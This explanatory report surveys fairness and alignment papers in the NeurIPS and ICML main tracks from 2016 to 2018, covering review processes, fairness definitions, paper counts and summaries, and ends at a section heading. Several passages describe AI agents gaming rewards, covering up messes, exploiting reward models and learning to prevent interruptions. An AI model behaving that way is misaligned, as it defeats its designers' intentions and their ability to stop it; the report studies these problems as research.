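# Fairness Papers in the Main Tracks of NeurIPS and ICML, 2016–2018

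## What is a main-track paper, and where did fairness research stand before 2016?

Fairness research in machine learning studies whether programs that make or inform decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, put some groups at an unjust disadvantage, and how to build programs that avoid this. Machine learning has two large general conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems, which was abbreviated NIPS in 2016 and 2017 and NeurIPS from 2018. Each has a main track of peer-reviewed papers that are published in its proceedings. Each also hosts separately organised workshops, which have lighter review and whose papers usually don't appear in the proceedings. Before 2016, fairness research appeared mostly in workshops and in the journals and conferences of neighbouring fields. By 2018, it had reached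 the main tracks of both conferences, and a fairness paper had won a best-paper award.

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, including learning goals from people and avoiding side effects. Alignment and fairness researchers both worry that a system trained to score well on a stated objective may do so in ways nobody wanted. NIPS and ICML accepted several alignment papers from 2016 to 2018, so the common claim that alignment stayed in the workshops while fairness moved into the main tracks needs checking. That requires some idea of what acceptance involves.

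### How a paper gets in

In *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), two of whom chaired the programme, describe that year's conference in detail. In 2016, 5,756 authors submitted 2,425 papers, and 3,242 active reviewers wrote 13,674 reviews. Authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. The reviewers worked under 100 area chairs, senior researchers who each handled about 20 to 30 submissions, much as an associate editor does at a journal.

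Most papers went to six reviewers. The area chair picked one, and software chose the other five, largely by comparing the paper's text with each reviewer's work. Three of the six came from a pool of volunteer authors, about 70% of whom were PhD students. Each reviewer gave four scores from 1 to 5, for technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. A 3 meant good enough for a poster (the top 30% of submissions), a 4 good enough for a talk (the top 3%), and a 5 good enough for an award (one in a thousand). Authors could then write a rebuttal, the reviewers discussed the paper, and pairs of area chairs decided whether to accept it.

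NIPS accepted 568 papers, about 23% of submissions. 45 were given as talks and the rest as posters, which authors explain in person to attendees who stop by. The programme chairs made the final choice of talks, partly to show the diversity of the field and expose attendees to thought-provoking ideas. This may have helped good papers on unusual subjects.

The scores are a loose guide to the decisions. Nearly 60% of them were 3 or higher, although the instructions reserved such scores for the top 30% of papers, so area chairs had to reject many papers that reviewers had rated as acceptable. Reviewers changed their scores after rebuttals in only 1,193 of the 12,154 reviews submitted beforehand. Shah and colleagues also compared submitted with accepted papers by primary subject area and found no systematic bias for or against any area. This is some evidence against a general prejudice, but comparing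 whole subject areas can easily miss bias around a topic as small as fairness or alignment was then.

Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In 2014 the NIPS chairs sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and that the second committee rejected about half of what the first accepted. A repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers gave nearly the same result. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of what the field values, and a single prize is probably even weaker evidence.

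ICML had a similar process but was smaller. According to the programme booklet, *32nd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2015), ICML accepted 270 of 1,037 submissions in 2015, with 105 area chairs, 786 reviewers and three reviews per paper. Every accepted paper got a 20-minute talk and a poster, and two won best-paper awards. There were also 20 workshops for what the booklet calls late-breaking research. ICML's *Call for Workshops* (2015) recommended workshops for "active research on new topics".

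Conference papers carry more weight in computing than in many other sciences. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, explained why in a 1999 memo to the people who decide on promotions. *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* puts the time to print at seven months for a conference paper and one to two years for a journal article. It also says that conference papers get four or five evaluations each, compared with two or three for journal articles, and that the leading conferences are generally more selective than the leading journals. The memo's case for counting conference papers depends on careful review, and workshop papers receive less of it. A hiring committee that cannot read everything can rely on the judgement of the specialists who reviewed a main-track paper. Proceedings also give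 later authors a permanent version to cite, which many workshop papers lack.

### Errors, rates and two definitions of fairness

Nearly all the fairness papers of the period concern supervised learning, in which a program uses past cases with known outcomes to fit a rule for predicting the outcomes of new ones. Three symbols recur in these papers. A is the protected attribute, a group characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Y is the true outcome, and Ŷ is the prediction. In a lending example, Y is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. Ŷ is also the decision in this example, 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if it refuses.

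Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Its program estimates each applicant's chance of repayment as either 0.8 or 0.3, and the lender approves everyone with an estimate of 0.8.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 48 | 32 |
| Approved, would default (false positives) | 12 | 8 |
| Refused, would repay (false negatives) | 12 | 18 |
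| Refused, would default (true negatives) | 28 | 42 |
| Base rate (share who would repay) | 60% | 50% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 16% |

The first four rows present the two-by-two table of errors as a list. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of actual repayers whom the lender approves. It is 48 out of 60 in Group 1 and 32 out of 50 in Group 2. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of actual defaulters whom the lender approves. A real lender could not fill in the whole table because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

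Demographic parity requires every group to receive positive decisions at the same rate, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2). This lender's approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. The lender could close the gap by approving 20 more people from Group 2, but all of them would have a score of 0.3, and about 14 would default. It could instead refuse 20 people it now approves in Group 1, but about 16 of them would have repaid.

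Calibration requires that, in every group, a share p of the people given a score of p have the outcome. The lender's scores meet this requirement exactly. Among people with a score of 0.8, 48 out of 60 repay in Group 1 and 32 out of 40 in Group 2, which is 80% in both groups. Among those with a score of 0.3, 30% repay in both groups. Yet a reliable borrower from Group 2 is considerably more likely to be refused than one from Group 1. Equalized odds, a requirement that entered the field in 2016, rules out such differences in error rates.

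Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, call such conditions statistical definitions. They are simple, anyone with the data can verify them, and they need no assumptions about how the data arose. But their guarantees apply to the average member of a group, not to any particular person. Chouldechova and Roth also explain how ordinary training can produce unintended unfairness. When a program that minimises total error cannot fit two populations equally well, it fits the larger one and makes more mistakes on the smaller one.

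### Fairness research before 2016

Computer scientists came late to these questions. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, traces them to research on hiring and standardised tests in the 1960s and 1970s. That first wave of research had already produced measures based on true positive rates and proofs that some fairness conditions are incompatible with others, but it ended without agreement on what fairness is or whether anyone should try to quantify it.

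The computing literature begins around 2008 in data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied rules such as "if the applicant has these features, refuse credit" and asked when they discriminate. Deleting the protected attribute was not enough, because a rule that mentions only a neighbourhood can work as a rule about ethnicity, which becomes clear once you know who lives there. Lenders' use of neighbourhoods in this way is called redlining. Pedreschi and colleagues defined it precisely and tested the definition on German credit records.

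Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, treated the problem as supervised learning from biased records, with the goal of making a classifier as accurate as possible without repeating the bias. They measured discrimination as the difference in positive rates between two groups, or the demographic parity gap. In their toy example, employers accept four of five men and two of five women, so discrimination is 40 percentage points.

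One of their remedies, "massaging", changes the labels of some borderline cases in the training data. Another, "reweighing", keeps the labels but makes some cases count for more. Across the ten applicants, the acceptance rate is 60%. Suppose each accepted woman counts as 1.5 people, each rejected woman as two-thirds of a person, each accepted man as 0.75 and the one rejected man as 2. Both sexes then have a weighted acceptance rate of 60%, and a classifier trained on the weighted data no longer learns a link between sex and success. Kamiran and Calders acknowledged that reducing discrimination generally reduces accuracy. They justified this by noting that the law in many countries forbids such discrimination whether or not it improves predictions.

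Even the vocabulary was unsettled. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, from the same period, avoids the word "discrimination", partly because data miners already used it to mean classification.

ICML published a main-track paper on fairness in 2013, *Learning Fair Representations* by Zemel, Wu and colleagues. They wrote, "Only recently have machine learning researchers considered this issue." They thought demographic parity was too weak by itself, because an employer could interview equal shares of two groups while deliberately picking unqualified people from one of them, expecting them to fail. So they also wanted similar individuals to receive similar treatment, an idea that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had formalised in 2012.

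Their method replaces each person's record with a blurred version. It learns a small set of K prototypes, which are points in the same space as the records, and describes each person by K probabilities, one for each prototype, with higher probabilities for nearer prototypes. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties. The first grows when the protected group and everyone else differ in their average probability of being assigned to a prototype, the second when the original record is hard to reconstruct from the probabilities, and the third when predictions of the outcome are wrong. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the K probabilities, so if those probabilities have equal averages across groups, the predictions do too, and demographic parity follows. Zemel and colleagues imagined that an impartial body would produce the blurred records and companies would use them to build whatever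 they liked.

They tested the method on German credit records, US income data and the records of 147,473 patients. It made the gap in positive rates very small on all three while keeping accuracy fairly high, and it did better overall than the two earlier methods they compared it with. On the income data, men's and women's probabilities of being assigned to any one prototype differed by at most 0.0027. When they reused the same blurred records to predict a second attribute, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap in positive rates fell by more than 97%.

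The paper ends by acknowledging that every formulation so far, including its own, aimed to remove all difference between groups, even where the groups differ in the outcome, as the two groups of loan applicants do. It calls for a definition that would not force equality or quotas, but does not offer one. Three years later, researchers had proposed many definitions but had not agreed on one. In *Fairness-aware machine learning*, which describes the field as of summer 2016, Žliobaitė (2017) counted dozens of measures, some of which contradicted each other, and complained that each fix suited only one algorithm and one situation.

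### The FAT/ML workshop

One main-track paper did not create a research community around fairness. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Richard Zemel proposed a fairness workshop for the 2012 NIPS conference. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2023) reproduce the proposal in slides for a talk given when the 2013 paper received ICML's Test of Time award. The workshop chair replied that the major concern was "about the amount of audience that the workshop will get".

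Hardt and Barocas organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014. The announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, quotes a White House report on big data from that year, which had warned of discriminatory effects even without discriminatory intent and called for more technical expertise to stop them. The organisers wrote that their workshop "takes up this call" and asked machine learning researchers, among other things, what would count as a meaningful formal fairness property.

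The mathematician Cathy O'Neil spoke on the closing panel and described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on the blog mathbabe. Michael Tschantz presented experiments with simulated web users, in which Google showed "men" far more advertisements for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000 than it showed otherwise identical "women". Sorelle Friedler proposed ranking people within their own group and using only that rank, which O'Neil recognised as affirmative action and approved of. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would prove an institution had applied the same algorithm to everyone. David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about their work with civil rights groups in Washington. Much of this would have been hard to submit to the main track, where reviewers scored technical quality and novelty. A workshop could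 also bring lawyers and policy people together with programmers.

FAT/ML met every year until 2018, when it announced its fifth edition, in Stockholm (FAT/ML, 2018). FAT\*, a separate conference with its own proceedings, grew out of it that year. In 2018, Chouldechova and Roth called fairness and transparency before the boom "a niche topic with a trickle of papers produced every year".

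## How much fairness and alignment work reached the main tracks in 2016–2018?

From December 2016 to December 2018, NeurIPS and ICML published at least 38 fairness papers and 8 alignment papers in their main tracks. Alignment work was therefore not confined to the workshops, although fairness had almost five times as many main-track papers. The comparison depends heavily on whether alignment includes research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a program. Many people count that research as AI safety, and including it raises the alignment total to about 50.

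### The count

These figures come from the titles of accepted papers, as listed by NeurIPS (2016, 2017, 2018) and ICML (2018), and in PMLR's *Volume 70* (2017), the proceedings of ICML 2017. A paper counts as fairness research if its subject is unfairness or discrimination between people. It counts as alignment research if its subject is getting an AI system to learn or respect what people want when the system's stated objective may be wrong or missing. Papers with unclear titles are classified by their content.

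| Conference | Fairness | Alignment | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| ICML 2017 | at least 2 | 0 | at least 1 |
| NIPS 2017 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ICML 2018 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 12 | 2 | about 25 |
| Total | at least 38 | 8 | about 42 |

The ICML 2017 row covers roughly the first four fifths of a volume arranged by authors' surnames, so its figures are minimums.

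A keyword search alone would give different numbers. It would wrongly include *The Everlasting Database: Statistical Validity at a Fair Price* and *Discrimination-aware Channel Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, which is about making networks smaller, and it would miss *Multicalibration*, which extends calibration to a very large family of groups. Even a person counting by title would miss papers that treat fairness as one application among several, such as *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* from 2016.

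The alignment column involves more judgement. It leaves out most research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goal from their actions. The alignment total would rise to 14 if it included the four omitted papers with that term in their titles, an ICML 2017 paper on training agents with human feedback, and a NIPS 2016 paper on safe exploration. Even then, it would be well under half the fairness total.

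Some of the growth reflects bigger conferences. NIPS accepted 568 papers in 2016, while ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2017* (2017) lists 679 and its *NeurIPS 2018* (2018) lists 1,009. Fairness papers rose from 0.5% of the programme in 2016 to 1.3% in 2017, then slipped to 1.2% in 2018. Alignment papers went from 0.2% to 0.6% and back to 0.2%. Both shares were very small, and a difference of two or three papers, which could easily be luck, would change the trend for alignment. The conferences also did not publish lists of rejected papers, so we cannot tell from these figures whether reviewers accepted a larger share of submissions on one subject than the other.

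### The fairness papers

Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* became the best-known fairness paper of 2016. Its NIPS page lists five keywords: learning theory; other classification; other machine learning topics; game theory and econometrics; and privacy, anonymity and security. None of them is about fairness, which suggests that it was not yet an established subject. The missing keyword did not necessarily send the paper to the wrong reviewers, because software used the text of papers to help choose reviewers.

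The other two fairness papers at NIPS 2016 addressed quite different problems. *Fairness in Learning: Classic and Contextual Bandits* was about programs that repeatedly choose between options while still learning how good each one is. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, was about language rather than decisions about people.

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector. A program learns the vectors from large amounts of text, giving similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. Adding and subtracting vectors can complete analogies. If you subtract "man" from "king" and add "woman", the nearest word is "queen". In an embedding trained on news articles, the same arithmetic turned "computer programmer" into "homemaker". Other programs use embeddings as input, for example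 to match CVs with job searches, so a stereotype in the embedding could affect which candidates employers see.

Their remedy begins by finding a gender direction, a vector g of length 1 that captures what pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man" have in common. For a word that ought to be neutral, such as "programmer", they then replace its vector w with

w − (w · g)g.

The number w · g measures how far the word leans towards one gender, so the formula removes that lean and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. A last step places pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" at equal distances from every neutral word, so that "babysit" is no closer to one than to the other. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 analogies to be stereotypes before the correction and 6% after it. Someone must decide which words should be neutral, and the method removes only the part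 of a stereotype that lies along the chosen direction.

In 2017, three of the nine fairness papers at NIPS used causal models, which are diagrams and equations that describe what influences what. The definitions in the previous section compare only rates, and two worlds with the same rates can have very different causes behind them. *Counterfactual Fairness*, by Matt Kusner and colleagues, instead requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. To check this, you use what you know about the person to estimate their background characteristics U, change the protected attribute A in the model, work out everything that would have changed as a result, and predict again. Formally, for a person with features x in group a, and for every other group a′,

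P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | x, a).

"Counterfactual Fairness" (NeurIPS 2017) gives the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them, even if it never records ethnicity. It could avoid this by estimating each driver's aggressiveness and basing prices only on that.

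Different causal models can fit the same data but give different answers about what would have happened. *When Worlds Collide*, by an overlapping group of authors, addresses this problem by seeking predictions that are approximately fair under several rival models at once. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues focus on which routes of influence are acceptable. For example, sex might affect university admission through the department an applicant chooses. People can disagree about whether that counts as discrimination, and the mathematics makes their disagreement explicit but can't resolve it.

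By 2018, fairness had spread across the standard topics of machine learning. There were fair versions of clustering, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and principal component analysis, a common way of compressing data. A researcher could add a fairness condition to a familiar problem and ask what the best solution was or how much the condition reduced accuracy. This gave a fairly small community many possible papers to write. The community was small at first, with Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth co-authoring both fairness papers in the ICML 2017 row.

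### The ICML 2018 prizes

According to ICML's list of awards, the two best-paper awards in 2018 went to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Lydia Liu and colleagues, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, by Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues, was one of three runners-up. Of the other two, one was about games between learning programs and the other was about summarising large matrices.

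Fairness papers therefore won two of the five honours, although they made up only about 2% of the papers. If ICML had chosen five papers at random, two or more would have been on fairness about once in 300 draws. One committee's choices in one year are limited evidence about a whole field, but somebody senior clearly thought that fairness papers could be among the best at the conference. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *Delayed Impact*, had helped organise the first FAT/ML workshop less than four years earlier.

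The other prize-winner can reasonably be counted as safety research. An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Attackers usually find these changes by computing a gradient, which they use to work out how to alter each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Athalye and colleagues showed that some of the many proposed defences only made the gradient useless to the attacker, while the harmful changes still existed. Seven of the nine recent defences they studied relied on this effect. Using substitutes for the missing gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

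No alignment paper, in the narrower sense used in the table, won an ICML prize that year. There was only one that could have.

### The alignment papers

Most of the eight alignment papers concern reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The designer chooses the reward, but an agent that is good at collecting it may still do things the designer never wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of rubbish it picks up may tip out the bin and pick up the same rubbish again.

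*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (NIPS 2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, models alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a quantity θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ at the start, so both players do better if the human teaches it and the robot learns it.

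Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as well as possible while the robot watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this can be a poor way to teach. In their navigation experiment, a person who is only trying to score well goes straight to the most rewarding place. A person who is trying to teach also visits other rewarding places, so the robot learns about those too. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who reported on the conference, compared this to the difference between showing a robot how to make coffee and letting it watch someone make coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also turned the two-player game into a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information. Standard methods solve such problems slowly. The alignment paper at ICML 2018 presented a much faster way to solve this one and dropped the assumption that the human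 acts perfectly rationally.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (NIPS 2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, deals with goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down or demonstrate. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a reward. If the clips' total predicted rewards are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

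e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises a clip's chance to about 73%. The agent then trains on the predicted reward, the person compares clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. In Atari games and simulated robotics, people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

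The cycle matters because an agent can exploit mistakes in the predicted reward. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Learning a reward from human comparisons later became a standard part of training chatbots. Few main-track papers on fairness or alignment from these years have had as much practical influence.

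*Inverse Reward Design* (NIPS 2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, was accepted as a talk. It treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as the last word. The agent assumes that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible true reward is:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

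Krakovna (2018), in *Deep Safety*, describes an agent that first encounters lava after training. Rewards that favour lava, forbid it or ignore it would all have led to the same behaviour during training, so the written reward gives no reason to prefer one of them. The agent is designed to be cautious when uncertain about the reward, so it goes around the lava. Krakovna found the results encouraging but noted that the experiments were in toy environments. She also pointed out that the same caution would make an agent avoid gold if gold had been missing from its training. A useful agent has to try some new things, and the method doesn't identify which ones.

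NIPS accepted two other alignment papers in 2017. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and colleagues addressed the problem that many different goals can explain the same behaviour. They assumed that a person has some preferences that stay the same across tasks, such as not wanting anything broken, and that the agent sees only the part of the reward specific to each task. The number of mistakes the agent makes before it learns the hidden preferences is limited if it can choose its own tasks, but not if someone else chooses them.

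*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues, is about how to stop an agent without teaching it to resist. Earlier research had considered one agent at a time. When there are several, an agent that is indifferent to its own interruptions can still learn to prevent another agent's. For example, if two self-driving cars are on a narrow road and people often stop the one in front, the car behind loses time and may learn behaviour that keeps the front car from being stopped. El Mhamdi and colleagues gave conditions under which interruptions do not change how the group learns.

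*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, was one of two alignment papers at NeurIPS 2018. It improved on the 2017 method by having people demonstrate each game before comparing clips. In seven of nine games, its agents did better than a program that only imitated the demonstrations.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, is a negative result about the whole approach of inferring preferences from behaviour. If you watch someone lose at chess, you may conclude that they want to win and play badly, or that they want to lose and play well. Behaviour results from a reward R and a planner p, the process that turns goals into actions, but watching the behaviour reveals only the combination p(R). The same behaviour fits both a rational person who wants one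 thing and a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the reverse.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't help here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One of them is that people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, mistakes included. The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to cover the peculiar ways in which people go wrong. A program that learns human preferences therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and it can't get all of these from observing behaviour. The other alignment papers do make such assumptions, and their success depends on whether the assumptions are right.

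### What stayed outside the main tracks

The claim that this work appeared mostly in workshops is more accurate for 2016 than for 2017. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, listed six papers relevant to long-term safety. Two were in the main conference: *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and a paper by Matteo Turchetta and colleagues on how an agent can explore an unknown environment without entering situations it can't get out of. Of the other four, one was at a workshop on deep reinforcement learning and three were at Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a workshop on making systems dependable outside the laboratory.

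The three papers at Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild were almost as serious as those in the main track. Armstrong and Jan Leike studied agents that learn about their reward while trying to maximise it, and so have an incentive to manipulate what they learn. Smitha Milli and colleagues examined the drawbacks of giving robots an incentive to let people switch them off. Zachary Lipton and colleagues worked on agents that stop making a catastrophic mistake, gradually forget it because they no longer encounter it, and then make it again. Their solution, "intrinsic fear", trains a separate model to estimate how likely a situation is to end in catastrophe within a certain number of steps.

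In 2016, Krakovna's main complaint was that most of the papers on her list concerned inverse reinforcement learning, and she hoped for a wider range the next year. She also mentioned two safety papers at another conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The 2017 paper on self-driving cars and other groups of agents extends one of them, *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Counting only NeurIPS and ICML papers therefore misses some peer-reviewed alignment research, as well as fairness research published at FAT\* and elsewhere.

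A year later, Krakovna described all four alignment papers in the main track. She had the impression that near-term AI safety had become mainstream and that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". She counted fairness as near-term safety, and particularly enjoyed Kate Crawford's keynote on it. Pieter Abbeel ended another keynote by asking how people could make sure that AI systems share their values, given that the systems might one day be smarter than people. Krakovna was not a neutral observer, since she worked on long-term safety and the Future of Life Institute, which published both reports, was funding research on it. But the main-track papers she described are on the official list, and both subjects came up in keynotes, which are prominent talks.

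NIPS 2017 also had an Aligned AI workshop, which Krakovna described as a longer-term version of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Gillian Hadfield gave a talk there comparing AI objectives with contracts. People who write contracts or design AI systems can't foresee every situation or define every term precisely, and the other party or the AI system may exploit the gaps. Krakovna thought AI designers had the harder problem, because people who sign a contract can fall back on some shared common sense. Like the legal and policy talks at the first FAT/ML workshop, Hadfield's talk suited a workshop better than the main track.

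Alignment and fairness both had workshops. Fairness had FAT/ML, but by 2018 it also had dozens of main-track papers and its own conference.

The most notable paper missing from the main tracks is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, which circulated as a preprint. It used a cleaning robot to explain five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one. It might need more supervision than people have time to give, try something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or behave badly in a building unlike the one it trained in. The paper set much of the field's agenda and became one of its most cited works, but it mostly proposed research for others to do, whereas main-track papers usually present a new method, experiment or theorem. A count of main-track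 papers therefore understates how much attention machine learning researchers were paying to alignment.

### Adding adversarial examples

Adding adversarial examples to alignment changes the comparison completely.

| Conference | Fairness | Alignment and adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | 3 | 3 |
| ICML 2017 | at least 2 | at least 1 |
| NIPS 2017 | 9 | 7 |
| ICML 2018 | 12 | 12 |
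| NeurIPS 2018 | 12 | about 27 |
| Total | at least 38 | about 50 |

Under this definition, fairness and safety were roughly level until the end of 2018, when safety moved far ahead. The ICML 2018 honours would also look more balanced, with two for fairness and one for safety.

Ian Goodfellow, who researches adversarial examples, argued at the Aligned AI workshop that they are connected to alignment. An advanced agent might learn a reward model of what people value, much as Christiano's agents did, and then search for whatever the model scores most highly. If the model has adversarial examples, the agent could find them without any attacker being involved, and get a very high score for something people don't want. Making the agent cautious when it is uncertain, as in *Inverse Reward Design*, would not be enough, because adversarial examples can make a model arbitrarily confident in a wrong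 answer.

This is a good argument that the research is relevant to alignment, but a weaker reason to count all of the roughly 42 papers as alignment research. Judging by their titles, most concern classifiers, attacks on them and ways to prove that small changes to an input can't fool them. Someone protecting a spam filter or a face-recognition system would have had the same reasons to write them, and reviewers could accept them without any view on whether advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals. The narrower figure of 8, or 14 on the generous count, is more informative for comparing how the two fields were received.

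## What did the 2016 equality-of-opportunity paper propose?

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt and colleagues proposed that a program should be equally good at recognising qualified people in every group. For a lender, this means people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their race or sex. They also showed how to adjust an existing program to meet this requirement without retraining it, and used American credit scores to estimate what meeting it would cost a lender.

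### The case against demographic parity

Like Pedreschi and colleagues in 2008, Hardt and colleagues thought that deleting the protected attribute was not enough, because other features can reveal it.

Hardt and colleagues also had two objections to demographic parity. The first, which Zemel and colleagues had raised in 2013, was that a lender could comply while choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in another. Hardt's team added that this could happen unintentionally if the lender had very little data about one of the groups.

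Their other objection is that demographic parity can rule out accurate decisions. A lender that knew exactly who would repay, and lent only to them, would violate demographic parity if repayment rates differed between groups, but Hardt and colleagues thought such a lender could hardly count as discriminatory. Hardt (2016) gives a medical example in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a post on Google's research blog. Heart failure is much more common in men than in women, so a program that predicted it equally often in both would have to miss cases in men or predict it wrongly in women.

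The heart failure example is more convincing than the lending one. A difference in repayment may result from past injustice, and someone who wants lenders to help correct that injustice could reasonably prefer equal approval rates.

### Equalized odds and equality of opportunity

Equalized odds requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of the group A given the true outcome Y. In other words, once you know whether someone would repay, learning their group tells you nothing more about whether the lender will approve them. When there are two groups and the outcome is yes or no, the condition is

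P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

With y = 1, the equation makes the true positive rates equal, and with y = 0, it makes the false positive rates equal. Equality of opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

This weaker condition protects people who would repay but does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default. The lender in the first section approved 80% of reliable borrowers in one group and 64% in the other, so it fails both tests.

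A perfect predictor satisfies both definitions, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. Hardt and colleagues presented this as a major advantage over demographic parity, since it makes fairness and accuracy compatible in principle. But a lender that refuses everyone or approves everyone also satisfies both definitions, so they are useful only alongside another goal, such as making few errors or earning a profit.

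### What the definitions can't distinguish

Hardt and colleagues call both definitions "oblivious" because they depend only on how often each combination of outcome, group and prediction occurs. An outsider can check them without seeing the program or the features it uses, which companies often keep secret. The drawback is that very different situations can produce the same statistics, as Hardt and colleagues showed with two imaginary cases.

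In the first case, an insurer knows two things about each applicant. X₂, such as a driving record, is related to the person's group only because the groups differ in how many good risks they contain. X₁, such as the language spoken at home, is useful only because it reveals the person's group. The most accurate score is the sum, R = X₁ + X₂. This looks like profiling, since two people with the same driving record get different scores if their families speak different languages.

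In the second case, a lender uses a single feature, X₃, such as wealth. One group is wealthier than the other, and a person's chance of repaying depends only on their wealth. The most accurate score is R = X₃, which seems much less objectionable.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two cases are statistically identical. A is 1 for half the people and −1 for the other half, and the good outcome occurs for about 88% of the first group and 12% of the second. Any oblivious test must therefore give the same result for R in both cases. R fails equalized odds in both, and the corrected score is R − A. For the insurer, X₁ equals A, so the correction removes the profiling and leaves the driving record. For the lender, the correction gives a person from the poorer group a score two points higher than that of an equally wealthy person from the other group. Hardt and colleagues call this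 a form of "corrective discrimination".

Access to the features would not be enough unless you also knew what they meant or what caused what. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommended using their definitions to find problems worth investigating. In their view, neither passing nor failing the test proves whether a program is fair. The causal definitions presented at NIPS a year later can tell the two cases apart, but only if people agree on the causal model.

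### Correcting yes-or-no predictions

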